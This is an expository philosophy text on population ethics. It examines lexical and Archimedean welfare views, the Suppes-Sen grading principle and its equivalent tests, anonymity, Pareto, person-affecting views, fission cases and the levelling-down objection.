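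Rendall restricts this priority, which matters for continuity. Suppose Robinson has a good life, and a million sweatshop workers with lives barely worth living are added to the population. If Robinson joins them in the sweatshop, everyone can have heating, padded chairs and a radio. Rendall thinks a world with only Robinson and his good life is better than this world of 1,000,001 slightly more comfortable workers. But once the workers exist, he thinks it is better if Robinson joins them. The earlier threshold rule implies the opposite, because Robinson would fall below the threshold.

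Rendall's priority therefore applies to comparisons between populations of different sizes, which same-size continuity does not restrict. It can still conflict with the stronger version of continuity. If the threshold is exactly 10 and populations entirely below it are ranked by total welfare, then (9, 9) is better than (10 − 1/k) for every k, but worse than (10).

### Lives as vectors

Other philosophers deny that a single number can capture a life's value. Thornley sets out a simple version of their view, called Lexical Totalism. Each life has a pair of values (h, l), where h measures higher goods such as autonomy and meaning, and l measures lower goods such as sensual pleasure. The life with the greater h is better, and l matters only if the two lives have equal h. To compare populations, we add up h and l separately across lives and apply the same rule to the sums.

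Haydn's life might then be (1, 0) and the oyster's (0, l), where l grows every day but never makes up for the missing higher good. The view avoids the Repugnant Conclusion if excellent lives contain higher goods and lives barely worth living don't. It is also transitive, and adding the same people to both populations never changes how they compare. Baker (2025), in *Non-Archimedean population axiologies*, argues against such views but attributes their popularity to their avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion while meeting the conditions of Gustaf Arrhenius's best-known impossibility theorem.

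With pairs, a certainty of Haydn's life is better than a one per cent chance of it, because 1 is more than 0.01. Thornley objects to instead keeping a single number and making Haydn's life infinitely valuable, because the chance and the certainty would then have the same infinite expected value.

If h and l can be any real numbers, these pairs can't be put on a real-number scale, for the same reason as with the ties between totals. If they are whole numbers, a scale exists, but adding up its values gives the wrong ranking. We could give Haydn's life the number 1 and every oyster life a number below ½, but then enough oyster lives would add up to more than 1. So a lexical totalist disagrees with the five axioms at an earlier stage than a defender of leximin does, by rejecting the lists of numbers for which continuity is defined.

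A view can use vectors without absolute priorities. Thornley's own proposal, the Imprecise Exchange Rates View, measures happiness, suffering, love and other aspects of a life separately, and allows a range of weights for trading them off. One population is at least as good as another only if its weighted total is at least as high for every admissible set of weights. The view gives up completeness but keeps the trade-offs gradual.

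### Thornley's dilemma

The main argument against lexical views uses a sequence of lives. The first life is wonderful, and each later life is slightly worse than the one before, for instance by one more second of pain, until the last is barely worth living. If, at every step, any number of the better lives were worse than some larger number of the slightly worse ones, then by transitivity any number of wonderful lives would be worse than some number of lives barely worth living. Lexical views deny this, so they imply that at some step, a certain number of the better lives, at level a, is not worse than any number of the slightly worse lives, at level b.

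Full existence independence strengthens this conclusion. If one life at a were worse than a million at b, then two at a would be worse than one at a and a million at b, which would be worse than two million at b. By repeating this step, we could show that any number of lives at a would be worse than some number at b, which contradicts what we have just found. So no number of lives at b is better than even a single life at a.

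Rank-discounted utilitarianism violates full existence independence, so it has only the weaker implication. With β = 0.9 and untransformed welfare, one life at 10 is worse than two at 9.9, but 44 lives at 10 are better than any number of lives at 9.9, even though the view satisfies continuity.

Lexical views therefore face a dilemma. If the ranking is complete, one life is better than any number of lives that each contain one more second of pain. If the ranking has gaps, enough of the slightly worse lives can be unranked against the single better life, but they can never be better than it. Toby Handfield and Wlodek Rabinowicz find such gaps suspicious because ordinary gaps end once one option improves enough. For example, a job with one more minute of work per week is worse than the original job at the same salary. As its salary rises, the two jobs may become hard to compare, but with a high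 enough salary the longer job is better.

Thornley argues that Archimedean views face much the same dilemma, this time with a sequence that runs from a good life to a bad one. One life that makes a population better is preferable to any number of lives that make it worse, so a complete ranking must again have a sharp boundary. One second of pain could turn a long life of great highs and lows from good to not good. If the ranking has gaps instead, Thornley shows that, under a further assumption about how gaps respond to small changes, some number of lives in the gap is neither worse than Heaven nor better than Hell.

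The parallel is strong for populations in which everyone has the same kind of life, but weaker for mixed ones. Under total utilitarianism, someone who drops from just above zero to just below it loses almost nothing, and a tiny gain for someone else makes up for it. Under Lexical Totalism, if one second of pain deprives a person of their last unit of higher goods, no amount of lower goods for anyone else makes up for that loss. Continuity rules out jumps of this kind on a real-number scale, and total utilitarianism has none. Thornley's argument therefore shows that sharp boundaries are hard to avoid, but it doesn't show that lexical boundaries are as harmless as the one at zero.

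### Is welfare finely graded?

A lexical totalist can reply that one second of pain sometimes makes a large difference to welfare. This reply denies Finite Fine-Grainedness, the assumption that we can get from any welfare level to any other in a finite number of slight steps. Arrhenius's six impossibility theorems in population ethics rely on this assumption, either in their proofs or to make their conditions plausible. It holds automatically on a real-number scale, since enough equal steps of any size cover any distance, but it can fail with pairs, because no number of steps in l changes h.

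The Haydn case supports the denial only if each extra day adds the same amount to the oyster's life. If each day added half as much as the day before, the oyster's welfare could stay below Haydn's forever on an ordinary real-number scale. It is also hard to see why the higher goods should disappear all at once, since friendship and autonomy seem to fade gradually as pain or hardship increases. In any case, Thornley's sequence requires only that the lives differ slightly in their descriptions, so calling one of the welfare differences large doesn't make the boundary any less strange.

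Risk creates a further problem, even if welfare is not finely graded. Suppose one option guarantees Haydn's life, while another gives a 99.9999% chance of it, along with an enormous amount of lower goods for other people. If we rank lotteries by expected quantities of each good, Lexical Totalism favours the guarantee however large that amount is. Thornley uses such cases in new versions of Arrhenius's theorems, which rely on the condition that enough benefits elsewhere can compensate for a slightly higher risk of a loss to one person. In an online discussion of Thornley's paper, *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Prospect Axiology*, one commenter gives the example of someone who thinks that one apple is better than any number of oranges, but who might still accept a slightly greater risk of missing out on the apple in return for a great many oranges.

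## The Suppes-Sen principle: origin, definition and what it ranks

The Suppes-Sen principle excludes rankings on which every gain in welfare makes a population worse. Such rankings can satisfy both order and continuity. The principle began as a proposal by the philosopher Patrick Suppes about justice between two people.

### Suppes on justice between two people

In *Some Formal Models of Grading Principles* (1966), which grew out of a 1957 draft, Suppes tried to fit moral principles into decision theory. He thought they should guide action indirectly, by ranking its possible consequences, and he called any such partial ranking a grading principle. One example was unanimity, which economists now usually call the Pareto principle. It ranks one distribution above another if nobody gets less and somebody gets more. Suppes thought that any administrator who ignored it "would be stoned out of office",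 but also that it settles very little.

His own relation, "more just than", goes further because it lets the two people exchange places. Suppose outcome x gives x₁ to the first person and x₂ to the second, while outcome y gives them y₁ and y₂. Someone who can rank all four consequences can compare x₁ with y₁ and x₂ with y₂, or swap the people in y and compare x₁ with y₂ and x₂ with y₁. Outcome x is more just than y if, in at least one of these two pairings, neither consequence in x is worse than its counterpart in y and at least one is better.

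Suppes applied his relation to the prisoner's dilemma. Police hold two suspects separately, and each can confess or stay silent. If both stay silent, each gets a minor conviction for vagrancy. If both confess, each gets a reduced sentence for the real crime. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other gets the maximum sentence. Each prisoner does better by confessing whatever the other does, so two self-interested prisoners both confess. The relation ranks mutual silence as more just than mutual confession, but it doesn't rank the two outcomes in which one prisoner goes free against either of these.

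Suppes added a rule of conduct so that such a sparse ranking could guide a player's choices. A player should choose a strategy that never leads to an outcome less just than some other outcome of the game, whatever the other player does. Staying silent meets this condition because it leads either to mutual silence or to the maximum sentence for the silent prisoner, and no outcome is more just than either. Confessing fails because it can lead to mutual confession, which is less just than mutual silence. Suppes admitted that a just prisoner does very badly against a selfish one, and he couldn't decide whether that counted against his theory.

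Suppes ended with a game in which the rule seems to give the wrong result. If we number the game's seven consequences from 7 for the best to 1 for the worst, players who follow the rule end up at (7, 1). Self-interested players end up at (5, 4), which he thought fairer. His relation doesn't rank these two outcomes, because 7 is better than both 5 and 4, while 1 is worse than both. He concluded that his theory worked only for a limited and perhaps small class of games, and that nobody could build an elaborate theory of action on a partial ordering alone.

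Suppes mentioned another weakness, which turned out to be serious. The relation depends on each person's own ranking of the consequences, and he had no principle to constrain those rankings.

### Sen's amendment

Suppes's definition allows Ann to judge what Bob gets by her own tastes. Suppose Ann would rather have one apple than two oranges, and Bob would rather have one orange than two apples, though both prefer more of either fruit to less. One distribution gives Ann two oranges and Bob two apples, and a second gives Ann one apple and Bob one orange. The first is more just by Ann's tastes and also by Bob's, since both prefer two apples to one and two oranges to one. Yet Ann and Bob each prefer what they get in the second.

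The economist Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that Suppes's relation can conflict with the Pareto principle. His book *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* treats the subject formally in a chapter reissued as *Impersonality and Collective Quasi-Orderings* (Sen 2017). Sen removed the conflict by requiring everyone to rank positions the same way, where a position is being a particular person in a particular outcome. If Ann is worse off with two oranges than with one apple, Bob must agree that she is. Sen also extended the relation from two people to any number by allowing any reassignment of positions among them.

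According to the two-person version that Sen states in *Welfare Inequalities and Rawlsian Axiomatics*, x is at least as good as y if each person in x can be paired with a different person in y so that nobody in x is worse off than their counterpart. If someone in x is also better off than their counterpart in that pairing, x is better. So if the two people in every pair are equally well off, x and y are equally good.

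When we write populations as lists of welfare levels, we assume Sen's amendment, because each life has one number regardless of who judges it.

### Three equivalent tests

Asheim and Zuber state the modern axiom in terms of ranks. If x and y have the same number of people, x[r] ≥ y[r] at every rank r, and x[r] > y[r] at some rank r, then x is better than y.

Suppose Ann and Bob have welfare (8, 2) in one population and (3, 9) in another. The Pareto principle doesn't rank these, because Ann is better off in the first and Bob in the second. But if we sort each population's welfare levels from lowest to highest, we get (2, 8) and (3, 9). The second is higher at both ranks, so it is better by the Suppes-Sen principle.

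A second test is closer to what Suppes had in mind. If Ann and Bob exchange positions in the first population, it becomes (2, 8), and both are better off in (3, 9). In general, x is better than y if the Pareto principle ranks x above some rearrangement of y.

The third test counts how many people reach each welfare threshold. The better population must have at least as many people at or above every threshold, and more at or above at least one.

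| Threshold | People who reach it in (8, 2) | People who reach it in (3, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or lower | 2 | 2 |
| Above 2, up to 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Above 3, up to 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Above 8, up to 9 | 0 | 1 |
| Above 9 | 0 | 0 |

The three tests always agree. Suppose first that x is at least as high as y at every rank. We can rearrange y so that each person has the same rank in both populations, and then nobody has less in x. Next, suppose that nobody has less in x than in some rearrangement of y. Everyone who reaches a threshold in the rearranged y also reaches it in x, so at least as many people reach it in x. Finally, suppose that at least as many people reach every threshold in x as in y. In y, everyone from rank r upwards reaches the welfare level at rank r, so at least that many people reach it in x, and x must be at least as high at rank r. If x passes one test with a strict gain somewhere,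 it does so on the others too, since otherwise the two sorted lists would be identical.

### Rank dominance and choice under risk

Saposnik (1981), in *Rank-dominance in income distributions*, based the comparison by ranks on John Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose principles for their society without knowing their own place in it. Someone who expects to be worst off will choose maximin. Saposnik considered someone who thinks they are equally likely to have any rank. If the income at every rank is at least as high in a first distribution as in a second, this person has no reason to prefer the second. Saposnik called this relation rank dominance.

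It has a close parallel in the theory of choice under risk. Dividing the numbers in the table by two gives the chance that a randomly chosen person reaches each threshold. One gamble first-order stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every threshold. An earlier theorem by James Quirk and Saposnik shows that this happens exactly when the first gamble has at least as high an expected utility for every increasing utility function.

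For populations of equal size, the theorem means that x rank-dominates y exactly when the sum of g(xᵢ) is at least as high as the sum of g(yᵢ) for every increasing function g. Saposnik also proved that rank dominance holds exactly when x scores at least as high as y on every formula, additive or not, that ignores who has which level and never falls when someone gains. Someone who accepts that the right formula is of this kind, but has no idea which one it is, can therefore conclude that x is at least as good as y if x rank-dominates y, and not otherwise.

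Saposnik (1983), in *On evaluating income distributions*, equated rank dominance with what he called the Suppes-Sen grading principle. Later papers adopted the double name, including Madden's (1996) *Suppes-Sen dominance, generalised Lorenz dominance and the welfare economics of competitive equilibrium*.

The same paper examines when the extra comparisons change which distributions are optimal. If (8, 2) and (3, 9) are the only attainable distributions, both are Pareto optimal, but (8, 2) isn't optimal by rank. If (9, 3) is also attainable, (8, 2) isn't Pareto optimal either, since both people do better in (9, 3). In general, the two kinds of optimality coincide when the attainable distributions meet a symmetry condition that Saposnik called equal opportunity. The Suppes-Sen principle can therefore eliminate Pareto-optimal distributions only when the available options favour some people over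 others. The condition holds whenever total income doesn't depend on how it is distributed.

### A pair the principle leaves unranked

Neither of the populations (1, 10) and (4, 5) passes any of the three tests against the other. The second is higher at rank 1 and the first at rank 2. More people reach a threshold of 3 in the second population, and more reach a threshold of 7 in the first. The theories in the earlier table also rank the two populations differently. Total utilitarianism ranks (1, 10) higher, with a total of 11 against 9, whereas prioritarianism with the square root as g ranks (4, 5) higher, by about 4.24 to 4.16.

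Suppes gives an everyday case with the same structure. An arbitrator has to choose trips for two people. The first person could go to Hawaii or New York, and the second to Florida or Chicago. The arbitrator knows them both and may easily rank the four trips, from best to worst, as Hawaii, Florida, New York and Chicago. But choosing between Hawaii with Chicago and New York with Florida may still be very hard, because the Hawaii and Chicago combination contains both the best trip and the worst.

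Such cases become more common as populations grow. Suppose we randomly assign 2n different welfare levels to two populations of n people each. The Suppes-Sen principle ranks the two populations with probability 2/(n + 1), and the Pareto principle with probability 1/2ⁿ⁻¹. For two people these are two thirds and one half. For ten people they are about 18% and 0.2%, so allowing people to exchange places lets us rank many more pairs, but most are still unranked. Real policies often move many people's welfare in the same direction, which makes dominance more likely than under random assignment.

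### How anonymity follows

Asheim and Zuber's version of the Suppes-Sen principle doesn't rank (8, 2) against (2, 8), because neither is higher at any rank. Sen's version makes the two populations equally good by definition. Asheim and Zuber's version gives the same result once we add continuity.

If we add 1/k to both numbers in (2, 8), where k is any positive whole number, the resulting population (2 + 1/k, 8 + 1/k) is higher than (8, 2) at both ranks, so it is better. As k increases, these populations converge to (2, 8), so by continuity (2, 8) must be at least as good as (8, 2). The same argument starting from (8, 2) shows that (8, 2) is at least as good as (2, 8), so the two are equally good. The argument works for any population and any rearrangement of it.

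Asheim and Zuber note that their first three axioms together entail anonymity. With their form of continuity, the argument doesn't use completeness or transitivity.

Deriving anonymity from the Suppes-Sen principle does require continuity. Suppose we rank populations by total welfare and break ties in favour of the one that gives more to the first person listed. This ranking is complete and transitive. It satisfies the Suppes-Sen principle, because a population that is at least as high at every rank and higher at some rank has a higher total. It also satisfies both existence-independence axioms if we put the added person at the end of each list, since the addition changes both totals equally and leaves the first person's welfare unchanged. But it isn't anonymous, because it ranks (8, 2) above (2, 8) merely because the first person has the larger number. It also isn't continuous, since (2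 + 1/k, 8 + 1/k) is better than (8, 2) for every positive integer k, but the limit (2, 8) is worse.

Leximin also violates continuity, but it is anonymous because it is defined by ranks alone. So someone who rejects continuity can still accept anonymity, but must assume it separately or adopt Sen's version of the principle.

Conversely, we can derive a Suppes-Sen ranking from anonymity, same-number Pareto and transitivity. Anonymity implies that (8, 2) is as good as (2, 8), and same-number Pareto implies that (3, 9) is better than (2, 8). By transitivity, (3, 9) is better than (8, 2). Anyone who denies this ranking must therefore give up at least one of the three.

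### Which theories agree

Total, average, critical-level and number-dampened utilitarianism agree with the Suppes-Sen principle on every pair of populations it ranks, and so do prioritarianism, rank-discounted utilitarianism and leximin. Each counts a gain at any rank as an improvement when the number of people is fixed. The critical-range view also agrees, although it leaves some populations of different sizes unranked relative to each other.

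Maximin doesn't quite satisfy the principle. It treats (2, 8) and (2, 9) as equally good because the worst-off person has the same welfare in both, whereas the principle ranks (2, 9) as better. But maximin never reverses a ranking that the principle gives.

Majority rule reverses some Suppes-Sen rankings. Suppose Ann, Bob and Cat have welfare levels (3, 5, 7) in one population and (4, 6, 2) in another. Ann and Bob are better off in the second, so it wins a vote by two to one. But sorted from worst off to best off, the second is (2, 4, 6), so the first is higher at every rank. Sen mentions majority decision as a method that violates the grading principle.

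Giving some people's welfare more weight because of who they are, or when they live, has the same effect. Suppes's paper includes a principle that multiplies each person's share by a chosen weight before adding, which he shows is compatible with the Pareto principle if all the weights are positive. It can still conflict with the Suppes-Sen principle. If Ann's welfare has a weight of 1 and Bob's a weight of 0.1, the weighted total is 8.2 for (8, 2) and 3.9 for (3, 9), but the Suppes-Sen principle ranks (3, 9) higher.

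This matters for climate policy. Asheim and Zuber point out that models of the climate and the economy, such as William Nordhaus's DICE, usually discount welfare over time, which gives people living centuries from now almost no weight. If Ann lives now and Bob in the distant future, such a model could rank (8, 2) above (3, 9). Rank-discounted utilitarianism instead gives less weight to whoever is better off, which is Bob in (3, 9) but Ann in (8, 2). The two kinds of discounting can agree if each generation is better off than the one before, but not if climate change makes later generations poorer.

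### Trade-offs, inequality and numbers

The Suppes-Sen principle can rank many pairs without these theories disagreeing because it never weighs one person's loss against another's gain once the populations are sorted. If one population is higher at some rank and lower at another, the principle leaves the pair unranked, whatever the sizes of the differences. It therefore doesn't rank (1, 1,000) against (1.01, 2), although the first population is 998 units higher at rank 2 and only 0.01 units lower at rank 1.

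This also means that we need very little information to apply the principle. To rank (3, 9) above (8, 2), we only have to know that Bob at 9 is better off than Ann at 8, and that Ann at 3 is better off than Bob at 2. We don't need to know by how much. If we replaced every welfare level with its cube, the principle would rank the same pairs in the same order. Sen observes that when we can compare people's levels of welfare but not their gains and losses, the only comparisons of total welfare we can still make are those of the grading principle.

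For the same reason, the principle doesn't imply that equality is better. It doesn't rank (5, 5) against (2, 8), because moving from (2, 8) to (5, 5) raises the worse-off person's welfare and lowers the better-off person's. It never ranks one population above another with the same total, since being higher at some rank and lower at none always gives a higher total. Ranking populations by the sum of the cubes of welfare satisfies the principle but puts (2, 8) above (5, 5), by 520 to 250.

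A modest addition makes the principle favor equality. We take all the two-person populations that are at least as good as (2, 8) on Sen's version of the principle and add every weighted average of them. One of these is (5, 5), halfway between (2, 8) and (8, 2). Sen reports a result by Charles Blackorby and David Donaldson, whose work on the subject appeared as *Utility vs equity* (Blackorby and Donaldson 1977). They showed that, for two people, the enlarged set contains exactly those populations that total utilitarianism and leximin both rank at least as high as (2, 8). (1, 10) and (4, 5) remain unranked against each other because the two theories disagree about them.

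Adding a stronger condition leads to leximin. Sen considers a condition for conflicts between two people in which the same person is worse off in both outcomes. The outcome that is better for that person must then be at least as good, however much the other person loses. We can apply this to (1, 10) and (4, 5) by comparing both with (2, 3). Moving from (1, 10) to (2, 3), the worse-off person gains 1 and the other loses 7, so (2, 3) is at least as good as (1, 10). By the Suppes-Sen principle, (4, 5) is better than (2, 3), so by transitivity it is also better than (1, 10). The same steps work whenever the worse-off person has more in one population than in the other.

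Sen finds this condition appealing when the sizes of gains and losses are not comparable, and much less appealing when they are. He calls the grading principle "quite harmless" in this respect, because every ranking it implies also follows from total utilitarianism.

The principle applies only to populations of equal size, so a theory can satisfy it and still rank every larger population above every smaller one, or the reverse.

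## Does it matter who has which life, and does every gain count?

Anyone who accepts transitivity can reject the Suppes-Sen principle only by rejecting anonymity or same-number Pareto. People who think a better outcome must be better for somebody tend to doubt only anonymity, while egalitarians tend to doubt only Pareto.

### The case for anonymity

The usual argument for anonymity is that ethics should be impartial. Henry Sidgwick, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002), thought it self-evident that, from the point of view of the universe, no one's good matters more than anyone else's.

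A weaker assumption is nearly enough to show that it doesn't matter who has which life. It says that a ranking never changes when we relabel the people in both populations in the same way. Goodman and Lederman (2024), in *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance*, call this Permutation Invariance. If Ann at 8 and Bob at 2 were better than Ann at 2 and Bob at 8, then swapping the names in both populations would show that the second is also better than the first, which is impossible. So neither can be better, and if the ranking is complete, they are equally good. With more people, we may have to repeat a rearrangement several times before everyone is back at their original level, but transitivity then gives the same result.

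Someone who rejects anonymity for finite populations must therefore either favour certain people by name or leave some pairs of outcomes unranked. The second option isn't absurd, since a ranking that uses only the Pareto principle favours nobody and leaves (8, 2) and (2, 8) unranked. But that ranking also leaves unranked every pair in which one person gains and another loses. Goodman and Lederman point out that it therefore can't rank benefiting many people above giving the same benefit to one other person.

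Anonymity also requires comparing one person's welfare with another's, so *The Impossibility of the Almost Pareto Principles* (2025) calls the usual axiom too strong for anyone who thinks such comparisons are meaningless. If Ann's welfare numbers only ranked her own possible lives, we could multiply them all by ten without changing that ranking. Then (8, 2) and (2, 8) would become (80, 2) and (20, 8), which are not rearrangements of each other.

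### Losses, complaints and partiality

Suppose Ann has 8 and Bob has 2, and we can move to a population where Ann has 2.1 and Bob has 8.1. This is an improvement under the Suppes-Sen principle, even though Ann loses 5.9 and is not comforted by Bob now having a slightly better life than the one she lost.

One way to take her objection seriously is to compare each person's welfare in the two populations and avoid the largest individual loss. Here this doesn't change the verdict, because Bob would miss out on 6.1 if we didn't move. But with three people, avoiding the largest loss can mean rejecting the population that the Suppes-Sen principle favours.

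| Population | Ann | Bob | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 9 | 1 | 5 |
| Q | 1.1 | 5.1 | 9.1 |
| R | 5.2 | 9.2 | 1.2 |
| S | 9.3 | 1.3 | 5.3 |

Q is higher than P at every rank. But Ann loses 7.9 if we move from P to Q, while Bob and Cat each lose only 4.1 if we stay at P, so a ranking by largest loss puts P above Q. Likewise, it puts Q above R, since Cat loses 7.9 in the move from Q to R, and R above S, since Bob loses 7.9 in the move from R to S. Yet all three people are better off in S than in P, so it must also put S above P, which creates a cycle.

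Complaints therefore make more sense in a theory of what we may do to people than in a ranking of populations. Ann's complaint may show that nobody has the right to impose the move on her, even if the resulting population is better.

The same reply works for partiality. If Ann is your daughter, you may think you have no duty to make her much worse off so that a stranger can end up slightly better off than she was. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most people would find it eccentric, if not monstrous, for a parent to see their child as merely one among millions. But you can accept an impersonal ranking of outcomes and still deny that it settles all our obligations. Thomas Nagel grants that everyone's good is equally important from Sidgwick's point of view, but asks whether that point of view should dominate our practical reasoning. Brad Hooker thinks an impartial assessment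 of moral rules would itself favour rules that let parents put their own children first.

Act consequentialists can't give this reply. They hold that we must always bring about the best outcome we can, so for them the ranking does settle what Ann's parents should do. William Godwin accepted such implications in 1793. He thought that if we could save only one person from a fire, we should save Archbishop Fénelon, whose writings would benefit thousands, rather than a chambermaid, even if the chambermaid were our own mother. People who disagree with Godwin have a reason to reject act consequentialism, but they can still accept anonymity.

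John Taurek raises a deeper objection: he denies that the goods of different people add up to an overall good. If a lifeguard can save either one swimmer or five others, he thinks the lifeguard should flip a coin, which gives everyone an equal chance. But we can conclude that saving the five is better without adding up different people's welfare. Suppose each swimmer has a lifetime welfare of 60 if they survive and 30 if they drown. By anonymity, saving the one is exactly as good as saving just one of the five. Saving the other four as well makes them better off and nobody worse off, so by Pareto it is better to save all five. Someone who agrees with Taurek must either reject anonymity as well as addition, or accept that saving the five has the better outcome and still defend the coin as a fair way to treat the six swimmers.

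### When the better population is better for nobody

Anonymity also applies when the two populations contain different people. Thornley's *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views* describes a choice between creating Amy at welfare 1 and creating Bobby at welfare 100. The Suppes-Sen principle ranks (100) above (1), but it is hard to say whom (100) is better for.

Two claims together imply that creating Bobby isn't better than creating Amy. The first is the Person-Affecting Restriction, that an outcome can't be better than another unless it is better for some person. It appeals to people who think that impersonal theories treat us as mere containers of value. The second is that existing can't be better for a person than never existing. The argument for it is that if existing were better for Bobby, never existing would be worse for him, but if he never existed, there would be no Bobby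 for it to be worse for.

Parfit raised the non-identity problem against the restriction. Suppose a woman can have a child now, who will have a life barely worth living, or wait and have a different child with a wonderful life. Most people think it would be worse not to wait. Yet the first child can't complain, since the alternative for that child was not to exist. The judgment that not waiting is worse therefore conflicts with an idea that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* quotes from Parfit, that the "bad" act must be "bad for" someone. Parfit gave up that idea for such cases and accepted that if the same number of people will live either way, it is worse if those who live are worse off than those who would have lived instead.

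According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, replacing the person-affecting intuition with an impersonal theory such as total utilitarianism leads to the Repugnant Conclusion. Anonymity alone doesn't, because it applies only to comparisons between populations of equal size.

A person-affecting ranking, such as one that compares two populations based only on the people who exist in both, can rank population A above B, B above C, and C above A.

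| Population | Ann | Bob | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 1 | – |
| Second | – | 2 | 1 |
| Third | 1 | – | 2 |

The second population is better than the first for Bob, the only person in both. The third is better than the second for Cat, and the first is better than the third for Ann. By anonymity, all three are equally good, because each contains one person at 1 and one at 2. *The Impossibility of the Almost Pareto Principles* also reports that applying a Pareto principle across different populations leads to cycles, and suggests that we may have to limit such principles to outcomes with the same people.

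### Narrow and wide views

Most recent person-affecting theories are about what we may do, and hold that we are permitted but not required to create people with good lives. Narrow views also permit us to create Amy at 1 instead of Bobby at 100. Thornley notes that a growing number of philosophers accept this verdict, which used to be the main objection to such views. Wide views require us to create Bobby instead. They typically treat Amy and Bobby as counterparts, as if they were one person who could have either life. *Person-Affecting Views and Saturating Counterpart Relations*, by Meacham, develops a theory of this kind to solve Parfit's problem. Wide views agree with the Suppes-Sen principle about Amy and Bobby, so only narrow views challenge anonymity.

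Thornley argues against narrow views by adding a third option, creating both Amy and Bobby at welfare level 10. Defenders of a narrow view then have three possible replies.

- It can still permit creating Amy alone at 1. But creating both would be better for Amy, add only a good life and make everyone equally well off.
- It can permit creating both at 10. But that leaves Bobby at 10 when he could have had 100, merely to add a mediocre life. Even total utilitarianism forbids this, since 20 is less than 100.
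- It can permit only creating Bobby at 100. But then adding an option that is itself wrong has made it wrong to create Amy alone, which was permissible before.

Thornley compares the last reply to a story about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, who chose apple pie over blueberry, learned that cherry was also available, and switched to blueberry.

A defender of the last reply can say that Amy has a complaint only once she could have had 10. Thornley answers that this complaint is a reason to give her 10, not to create Bobby instead, since Amy then gets no life at all. This seems right if we want to explain the verdict by what is good for Amy. If (100) is better than (1), that easily explains why creating Bobby alone is right, but the same explanation applies when there are only two options. Someone could accept that ranking and still permit parents to choose the worse outcome, and their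 narrow view then wouldn't conflict with anonymity.

Wide views have a different problem. Suppose you first decide whether to create Amy at 1, and later whether to create Bobby at 100. Creating Amy seems permissible, and on a person-affecting view, declining to create Bobby seems permissible too. But if you create Amy and then decline to create Bobby, you end up with Amy alone, which a wide view forbids when you must choose between the two children. The view has to forbid creating Amy, require you to create Bobby only if you have already created Amy, or make the verdict depend on whether the two choices are made together or separately. Thornley finds all three implausible. This makes it harder to combine ranking (100) above (1) with complete freedom about whether to have children, but it doesn't count against the ranking itself.

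### A person who splits in two

Thornley argues in *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views* that these theories also depend too much on who is identical to whom. Suppose surgeons can divide Anna's brain and put each half into a replica of her body, creating two people, Lefty and Righty, who would both have her memories and character. Without the operation, Anna has a life at welfare level 80. With it, she has 70 beforehand, and Lefty and Righty have 100 each afterwards.

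Anyone who holds a person-affecting view must decide whether Lefty and Righty are extra people, whose good lives we have no duty to create. If they are, the view at least permits us to refuse the operation, and many versions require us to, because Anna gets only 70 from it. But the operation seems good for Anna. If only the left half of her brain had survived, she would have had a wonderful life to look forward to as Lefty, and it's hard to see how Righty's survival could make that worse.

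If Lefty and Righty aren't extra, their welfare counts in full, and the view has the problems it was supposed to avoid. Most of these theories add up the welfare of people who aren't extra, so they imply that it would be better to split everyone with a wonderful life into a large enough number of people whose lives are barely worth living.

Counting Lefty and Righty at half weight doesn't help either. Suppose Anna has 10 before the operation, and Lefty and Righty each have 60 afterwards. At half weight, the total is 70, less than the 80 she would have had without the operation. If instead Lefty gets 90 and Righty gets 10, splitting seems better for Anna than not splitting, since her own 10 and Lefty's 90 already make 100. Giving them 60 each seems better still, because it is more equal and has a higher total, so it should also be better for Anna than not splitting.

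How much this helps anonymity depends on the theory. Ralf Bader's same-number utilitarianism ranks populations of equal size by total welfare and doesn't rank populations of different sizes against each other. It satisfies the Suppes-Sen principle and never counts adding a person as an improvement. Thornley objects that the operation changes the number of people, so the theory can't rank it above leaving Anna alone, even when it seems better for her and wonderful for the other two. Fission is also a problem for the Suppes-Sen principle. Anonymity spares us from deciding which of the later people is Anna, but the principle applies only to populations of equal size, so we still have to decide how many people there are.

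### Does every gain count?

Same-number Pareto ranks (1, 2) above (1, 1) because one person is better off and nobody is worse off. *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings* (2025) distinguishes this strong Pareto principle from a weak one, which ranks a population higher only if everybody gains. The weak principle does not rank this pair.

Several theories conflict with the strong principle. For two people, we can express some of these theories as total welfare minus k times the gap between the better off and the worse off, where k varies by theory.

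| k | Theory | Value of (1, 1) | Value of (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Total utilitarianism | 2 | 3 |
| ⅓ | Rank-discounted utilitarianism with β = 0.5 and untransformed welfare | 2 | 2⅔ |
| 1 | Maximin | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | Strong egalitarianism | 2 | 1 |

One more unit for the better-off person raises the total by 1 and the penalty by k. Same-number Pareto is therefore compatible with caring about equality, as long as k is below 1. At k = 1 the gain adds no value, and above 1 it makes the outcome worse. Strong egalitarianism can even violate the weak principle. With k = 2, moving from (1, 1) to (2, 5) lowers the value from 2 to 1, although both people gain.

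A threshold view, on which people only need enough and welfare counts only up to that level, can also give no weight to the gain. If the level is 1, the two populations are equally good. So are (1, 1) and (100, 100), which is a more serious problem because it also violates the weak Pareto principle. Maximin avoids this second problem, since it ranks (100, 100) higher.

People who like maximin or a threshold view might use total welfare to break ties. That would satisfy Pareto, but not continuity. For two people, maximin with this tie-breaker is the same as leximin. To satisfy both axioms, a theory has to give every gain some weight even when there is no tie to break.

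### The levelling-down objection

Strong egalitarians have to say that (1, 2) becomes better if the second person loses a unit of welfare and nobody gains. Parfit called this the levelling-down objection, and he also aimed it at moderate egalitarians. If equality is good in itself, taking the unit away is an improvement in one respect, even if it makes things worse overall. By the same reasoning, blinding sighted people would be an improvement in one respect if others were blind.

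Moderate egalitarians can reply that this is what it means to hold more than one value. They think that (1, 1) is more equal, but that the extra welfare in (1, 2) matters more. Since their overall ranking satisfies same-number Pareto, the objection gives them no reason to change it. Larry Temkin also rejects the assumption behind the objection, that nothing can be better in any respect unless it is better for someone. The non-identity problem is a reason to doubt this assumption, because creating Bobby at 100 seems better than creating Amy at 1 even though it may be better for nobody.

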